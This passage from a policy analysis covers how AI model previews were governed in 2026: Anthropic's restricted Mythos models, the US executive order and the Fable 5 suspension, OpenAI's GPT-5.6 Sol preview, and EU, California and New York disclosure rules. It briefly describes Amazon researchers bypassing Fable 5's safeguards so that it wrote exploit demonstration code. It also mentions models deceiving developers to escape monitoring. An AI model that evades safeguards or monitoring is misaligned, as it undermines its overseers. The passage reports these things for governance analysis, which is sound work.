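Finally, rivals may release similar models without waiting for defenders. Anthropic agrees, and uses this as an argument for the program. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards, so defenders needed a head start. By then OpenAI had announced Daybreak, which Gizmodo described as much less secretive and open to applications from anyone. If competitors are close behind, a restriction by one company can only delay wider access, and its value depends on how many important flaws defenders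 fix during the delay. The public record suggests that they fixed only a small share of those in open-source software, and partners have not published enough to show whether they did better.

Anthropic never set a date for ending the restriction. It said it would release models of this class more widely once it had much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet developed in June. On October 6 it announced that Glasswing members would move to "Specialized Access", one of three tiers in a program that security professionals can apply to join. The program includes newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which does not have "preview" in its name.

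## GPT-5.6 Sol and the US government's review before release

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, as a "limited preview" for about 20 customers. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone but limited access because the US government asked it to, whereas Anthropic had decided on its own to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The GPT-5.6 Sol preview ended 13 days later, after the Trump administration agreed to a wider launch.

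No statute required OpenAI to wait. The government based its request on a voluntary program that officials had not finished designing, and made it two weeks after forcing Anthropic to take two models offline.

### The executive order of June 2

Officials had worried about Mythos Preview since April, and some publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before companies can sell them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that President Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Both the May draft and the order he signed on June 2 ruled out a licensing system.

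*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the signed order, concerns models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set using classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Neither a preview label nor other kinds of danger affect that decision. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless it was also good at hacking.

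A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The text doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release. News reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead described this as a review of up to 30 days before public release.

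Participation is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the program, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a finished procedure to follow when they released new models in June.

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could help with the backlog Project Glasswing had exposed.

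### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic did not call either a preview.

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter cited national security authorities and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable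 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

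Anthropic had an interest in that result, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His finding does not completely settle the matter, because a bypass that produces only harmless results in one test might produce harmful ones for a more skilled user. Officials may have had that in mind, but they have not published their evidence.

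A senior administration official gave Fox Business a different reason, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This complaint is more about the company's conduct than the model's capabilities, and a company can prepare for a test of its model more easily than for a judgment about its attitude.

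Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the recall is strange, because CAISI's assessment covers the safeguards that were in place when the government acted.

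On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who its users were. Restoring it first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use a model. Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before restoring it to its other partners, including those abroad.

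The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. When the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests preclearance, which the administration had ruled out four weeks earlier.

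Anthropic also made new promises to give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A scale like this might have prevented the June dispute, or at least focused it on specific criteria.

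Pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic from any of this. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after the release, one new finding was enough to close the model to everyone. A review before release can't fully protect a developer, because people will always find new ways around safeguards once a model is in use. Regulators also need an agreed way to respond to those findings.

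### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

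In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the government's review but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company described the limited preview as a short-term step toward general release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened a post about the launch with "Bad news".

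In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. But The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. That would give the government much more control over the launch than receiving a list would, because it would decide which companies get a commercial advantage. OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers when the preview began.

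OpenAI published a system card with the preview and said it would add more evaluation results at the wider launch. People outside the partner group could therefore read about the model's safety tests almost two weeks before they could use it on July 9. Google had done the reverse with Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which the public could use before they could read about its safety tests.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.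 It acknowledged that its tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

OpenAI wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Twenty selected organizations can answer part of that question, particularly for security research. But they are a poor sample of ChatGPT users, and OpenAI limited the preview to its API and its coding tool, Codex. Many problems with false alarms would probably appear only after the public launch.

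Here "preview" mainly described who could use the model, which is different from what Google meant by "experimental". OpenAI had intended an open launch that day, so it apparently thought the model was ready.

CAISI carried out the government's tests, and a source confirmed on July 7 that OpenAI could go ahead, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The order gives CAISI no explicit role. Under the order, the commerce secretary is consulted on the program's design through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and the NSA's director decides on each model. GPT-5.6 therefore went through an improvised review before the official one was ready.

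Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI broadly released all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, on July 9. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made changes during its talks with officials but did not describe them. He welcomed government testing so long as the process was understandable. The undisclosed changes are the best available evidence that the review achieved something, but outsiders cannot tell whether they fixed a serious weakness or were minor adjustments.

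| | First release | What limited access | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, to selected partners | Offline from June 12; back for some US organizations from June 26 | None planned at launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, to the public | Offline from June 12 | July 1, with a new filter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, to about 20 customers | Government request | July 9, after changes OpenAI did not describe |
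| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, limited | Staged release | About two weeks later |

### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

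Officials discussed the framework with large technology companies the next day. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the meeting revealed that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run. An exemption would spare small developers a process designed for the largest companies, and a staged release makes little sense for a file that anyone can copy. But a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a dangerous open model would arguably need more checking before release. Whether the exemption is sensible depends on how the framework defines "lower-cost", which is not publicly known.

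By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had objected to the secrecy and asked the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up that hopes to build a leading model needs to know what the government will ask of it, perhaps more than OpenAI does, because it can't contact the commerce secretary directly.

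The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

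### Gemini 4 Argon, outside auditors and the UK institute

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group on September 30 and made it generally available about two weeks later. The gap was close to OpenAI's 13 days and much longer than the four days Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer planned a staged release or officials requested it. OpenAI made this clear by announcing that the government had requested its staged release. Because the framework is still secret, Google's customers can't check the timing of Argon's release against any rules. If short limited releases become normal, it would help for developers to disclose who chose the first users and what had to happen before everyone else got the model.

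The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 29 may provide another check. Its deadline for outside auditors, one of its first, is December 31, 2026, so there are no results to judge yet. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run the tests it described, even if the government's results stayed classified. But an audit of the company would not explain why officials had delayed or cleared a model.

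Independent testing may shrink because the UK AI Security Institute reportedly would not receive some new models. The institute had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards, and it answers to the UK government rather than the US government, which decides on American releases. Without the institute's results, the public would depend more on developers' own reports and on US officials who are not obliged to publish anything.

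### The administration's reasons and the objections

The administration presents the order as a way to protect computer networks without slowing the industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, put part of the responsibility on Anthropic. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

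Sacks has a point about the sequence of events. In April, Anthropic said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and two months later it put one on general release with new safeguards. A government that believed the April warning had good reason to check those safeguards closely. That reason is much stronger than the public reasons for the June 12 directive, which was issued after a demonstration whose results other models could apparently match.

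Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Stamos was harsher about the action on Fable 5, saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed it had a factual basis. He thought the action would mostly help China.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the June standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds.

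The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were offline, so it knew what could happen if it refused. The paper also points to the administration's other disputes with Anthropic, including an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and warns that officials could use access to models to reward friends. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.6, but the danger is that outsiders would have no way of finding out if it had.

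The center says the directive starkly contradicts the order's ban on licensing. This criticism is fair politically but weaker legally. The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorize licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce relied on export controls, which do not depend on the order.

It is less clear whether export controls reach this far. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not disclosed the directive, so lawyers have had to rely on Anthropic's description. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that those rules fit poorly here, partly because the answers a chatbot might give do not exist yet. The Commerce Department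 could in principle have added the model to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Other critics think the order is too weak. Just Security published an argument that the classified benchmark is a sound basis for reviewing models, but that the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding. Someone who holds this view could still object to what happened in June, because a mandatory review with written rules might well have disrupted Anthropic less than a voluntary one backed by an unexplained directive.

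### Criteria, appeal, reporting and expiry

Officials have some good reasons to keep the criteria for a cybersecurity review secret. If they published the whole benchmark, developers could train models to do badly on it, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the NSA cares about. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the level of harm that worries it and the qualifications for trusted partners without releasing any test questions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) was among the calls for explanations in August.

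The NSA's director has a central role in setting the standard and applying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while the government keeps the final decision. These centers already work on classified projects and do not depend on money from AI developers. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would add time to a review that is supposed to last no more than 30 days, but publishing the criteria would not delay it.

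The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company could still sue under other laws, but a lawsuit would probably outlast the few weeks in which a new model is most valuable. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and got Fable 5 back after 19 days. A customer left off a partner list has even less recourse, because without published criteria it can't show that officials misapplied them.

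The order also does not require anyone to report to the public or to Congress. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Almost everything known about the two reviews came from the companies or from journalists' sources. Each company could choose how much to disclose. Anthropic described the bypass and its fix in some detail, while OpenAI did not explain its changes. The order does not require anyone to monitor a model after release or to report incidents, though Anthropic voluntarily promised to do some of this.

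The 30-day limit covers only the government's early access. The order does not set a date by which a limited preview must end, or provide that a developer may go ahead if officials fail to respond. OpenAI's 13-day delay was short, and a similar one would be worth accepting to find a serious flaw. But OpenAI had no deadline to rely on when it told customers to expect the model "in the coming weeks", and the order would not give the next developer one either.

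## When duties begin under EU, California and New York law

Three laws set a deadline for a safety report, unlike the voluntary commitments Google accepted in 2023 and 2024 and the US executive order of June 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws has a separate rule for previews. A developer's duties depend mainly on when it makes a model available, which EU law and state law define differently.

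### Placing a model on the EU market

Most of a developer's duties under the AI Act begin with "placing on the market", which the Act defines as the first "making available" of a model in the EU. Making available means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

A developer can't postpone its duties by calling the first version a preview, because the first supply counts. General availability, which Google treated in 2025 as the point when a full report was due, has no special status in the Act. The European Commission also regards all versions a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. A series of previews would therefore normally count as one model, which the developer placed on the market once and has to keep documenting.

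According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, a developer that used an unreleased model to decide which customers to ban might have legal duties before any outsider had access to it.

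The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This exclusion mainly covers work inside the company and with outside testers. Most previews serve as tests, since companies want feedback, but the exclusion does not cover them once the company supplies the model to customers. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules.

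A non-commercial release, such as a university sharing a prototype with other researchers, would also fall outside the definition. A company would struggle to claim that a preview meant to improve something it sells is non-commercial. It could instead keep the preview out of the EU, but the Commission may still treat the model as on the EU market if a foreign customer builds it into a product sold there, unless the developer has clearly ruled that out.

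### Duties of general-purpose model providers

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name is a "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Certain open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

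Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

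A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which may happen before training ends. Regulators may therefore know about a powerful model months before its first preview.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request information, access to a model or a recall, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the duties took effect but before the Commission could enforce them. Gemini 4 Argon came out after enforcement began.

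### The Code of Practice

The Act is vague about how much testing is enough and what a provider should report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025.

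A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Release therefore depends on evidence, but the company sets its own criteria. It must write them into a safety framework, finalize the framework at least two weeks before the release, and leave a margin for errors in its tests.

By the time of the release, the company must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside testers. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous-capability results, so it would have fallen far short of these requirements.

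The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must immediately submit an interim report that explains its decision to proceed and describes any major changes in the wider risks. Google published its first card 16 business days after the March 2025 release, so it would have missed the extended deadline by a day.

However, the Model Report is for the regulator. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore meet the European deadline without publishing a summary for the people using its preview. Under the Code, officials would have received Google's test results in 2025, but the researchers and politicians who were asking for them might not have.

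The Code handles frequent updates better. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for safety, it must reassess the risks and update the report before offering the new version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away. A company doesn't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so Google's decision to rerun only some tests on its May 2025 preview might have been acceptable if that version was similar enough to the earlier one.

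After release, signatories must keep looking for signs that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, paying people to find faults and watching public forums for misuse. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least about as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's safety criteria. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These duties go far beyond what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promise in their preview contracts.

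The Code also lists staged access as a safety measure. A company can limit a model to vetted users at first and let in more people as monitoring results arrive. Elsewhere, the Code describes restricting how a company makes a model available on the market, which suggests but does not establish that a limited release is still a market release.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are the same for a preview and a finished model.

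### Real-world testing of high-risk systems

The AI Act contains something close to a provisional authorization for "high-risk" AI systems, but not for general-purpose models such as Gemini or GPT-5.6. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. A company can test one of these systems on real people, outside a laboratory, before placing it on the market.

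Article 60 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a company to write a testing plan and get the national regulator's approval before testing. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The US order of June 2026 does not provide for automatic approval when a regulator fails to answer.

The company must usually register the test in an EU database, and qualified people must oversee it. The test can last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six months after notifying the regulator. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem immediately or pause testing until it does.

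Participants must give informed consent before they take part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* reproduces the rule, which requires the company to explain clearly what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible. In those cases the test must not harm participants, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards.

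Finally, people must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. For example, a bank testing a system that scores loan applications must still be able to approve someone the system wrongly rejected. Unlike a warning label, this condition limits the harm that an undiscovered fault can do.

A test that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market. The company must accept supervision and a deadline to qualify, whereas a developer can call a model a preview without doing anything else. A similar scheme would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. A company could ask users for consent, but it could not undo the effects of every answer they had acted on, and those effects can harm people who never consented.

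In July 2026 the EU widened this regime with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The earlier text, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, covered only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The new text adds AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A new Article 60a also lets each member state set its own testing rules for AI in vehicles, aircraft, machinery and some other products.

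Article 60a carries over most of the original conditions, including consent and the time limit, but not the one on reversibility. This is understandable, because braking too late cannot be reversed, but the EU has dropped the condition for some of the products that can cause the most immediate physical harm. National rules must still ensure a high level of protection, but the amendment leaves most of the details to each country.

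The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the testing rules, which took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

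Until the end of 2027, a company can sell many of these systems without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to accept the stricter conditions of an approved test. There will probably be little evidence before then of how well the testing rules work.

The amendment may eventually create something closer to a supervised preview. It allows the AI Office to set up a "sandbox", a controlled testing environment, for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. In principle, this could include a chatbot from Google or OpenAI. But the AI Office does not have to set up the sandbox, and small companies would get priority.

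### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can have systemic risk under EU law but fall outside SB 53.

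The duty to publish a safety report begins when a developer deploys a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as making the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying ...". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It sets no minimum number of users and does not require public access or payment, so giving a single customer access can be enough.

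A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

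If Google repeated its 2025 release today with a model above the compute threshold, it would break SB 53's reporting rule on the first day, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's 15-day delay. The report must also be public from the start. Developers can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

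SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and sets no minimum standard of safety. A large developer could publish worrying results and still deploy the model, as long as it followed its own safety framework and did not mislead anyone. The developer also defines in that framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that updates a preview every few weeks therefore has some control over how often it must report. But it has to publish its definition, so one that excluded obviously important changes would be easy to criticize.

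California imposes no general duty to monitor a model after release. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This applies whether or not the developer has deployed the model.

Under SB 53, unauthorized access counts as an incident only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly used the model without stealing it or hurting anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report this to California. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is wider, but it is unclear whether a few people using a vendor's access would be serious enough to count. SB 53 also treats it as an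 incident, even if nobody is injured, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. For a company that just passes the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that size would not stop a company that saw a large commercial advantage in releasing early. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit are probably stronger incentives to comply.

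SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law, so the public will not see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries every year from January 1, 2027. It can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead, if that standard is at least roughly as strict as California's. The June executive order could not serve as that standard because it does not require incident reports.

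### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date it takes effect. The act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, and it uses the same compute threshold as California's law.

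The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment left the core transparency duties largely intact and changed the definition of a large developer from one based on compute to one based on revenue. The cutoff is $500 million a year, as in California.

Under the amended act, developers must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm adds that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. A business that builds an app on a preview therefore does not have to publish its own report, even if the app has far more users than the preview did, so the app's users have to rely on the original developer's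 report.

New York differs most from California in how fast developers must report incidents. Developers have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The faster report is more useful for a preview that the developer may replace within weeks, though the developer will often know less about the cause.

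In New York, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York aims civil enforcement at these companies, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and Pozza and colleagues note that the office can make rules. California gave no agency a general power to make rules about what counts as deployment.

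### Three releases under each law

The table below applies the laws to three releases by a large developer whose model exceeds every compute threshold. The New York results depend on the state treating deployment as California does, which is likely because the amended act closely follows SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | California, and probably New York |
|---|---|---|
| Free public access to an "experimental" model | Duties apply from the first day | Public report due by the first day |
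| Access for 20 selected customers | Duties apply if customers in the EU use the model for their own work; less clear if they only test it | Public report due unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
| Access for outside evaluators only | Probably not on the market, though the provider may already have to notify the Commission | No public report, but incidents still count |

The public release is the clearest case. Under EU law, the "experimental" label does not matter once a company offers the model to people in the Union as part of its business. In California, a developer could argue that it released the model mainly to evaluate it, since Google has said it uses experimental models to gather feedback. That argument is weak for a free app, because most people use it to get help with something. SB 53 also calls for courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes,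 and a court that did so would probably not let the exclusion cover a model released to millions of ordinary users.

Giving 20 customers access is a harder case because the answer depends on how they use the model. If they use it to write software or serve their own clients, the developer has deployed it under California law and, if some of them are in the EU, has probably placed it on the market there. If they only run tests and send back the results, the developer has a good case that this is still evaluation. Many previews involve both, and SB 53 has no test for which purpose is primary.

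In such a dispute, a developer could cite contract terms like OpenAI's, which offer previews for testing and evaluation, as evidence. But a customer trying out a model to decide whether to buy it is evaluating the product for its own benefit, which is probably not what California's legislature meant by evaluation. Google would have particular trouble using this defense for previews that it allows customers to use in live products.

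A developer can avoid the problem by publishing a system card at the start of a limited preview, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. OpenAI therefore did not need to show that those customers were only evaluating the model. A card published then would meet California's deadline under either reading, provided it covered everything the law requires.

Claude Mythos Preview is less straightforward, because many partners were using it weeks before Anthropic published its system card, when SB 53 was already in force. If those partners were mainly helping Anthropic evaluate the model, no report was due yet. If they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software, and the model was above the compute threshold, the report was late. The main purpose is not clear from the public record. Any rule based on purpose is hard to apply here, because testing a model on real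 software can serve both purposes at once.

California's exclusion fits best when a developer gives access only to outside evaluators. Under SB 53, a large developer must still have a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its own internal use, and report critical safety incidents. The exclusion should stop applying if evaluators keep the model after the tests and start using it in their ordinary work.

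The EU's position on evaluators is a little harder to interpret. The Act does not cover testing before a model reaches the market, but the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, and signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. This probably means that a provider has to prepare during development, while its main reporting duties begin on release. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a powerful model that a company tested with outsiders but never put on the market.

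No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether a preview triggers any of these duties. There has been little time for a ruling, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August and New York's law is not yet in force. California's attorney general could bring a case now, but companies that publish a system card on the first day of a preview give the state little reason to test the definition in court. New York's new office may be the first to clarify it, because it can write a rule without waiting for a violation.

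## Accelerated drug approval and late confirmatory trials

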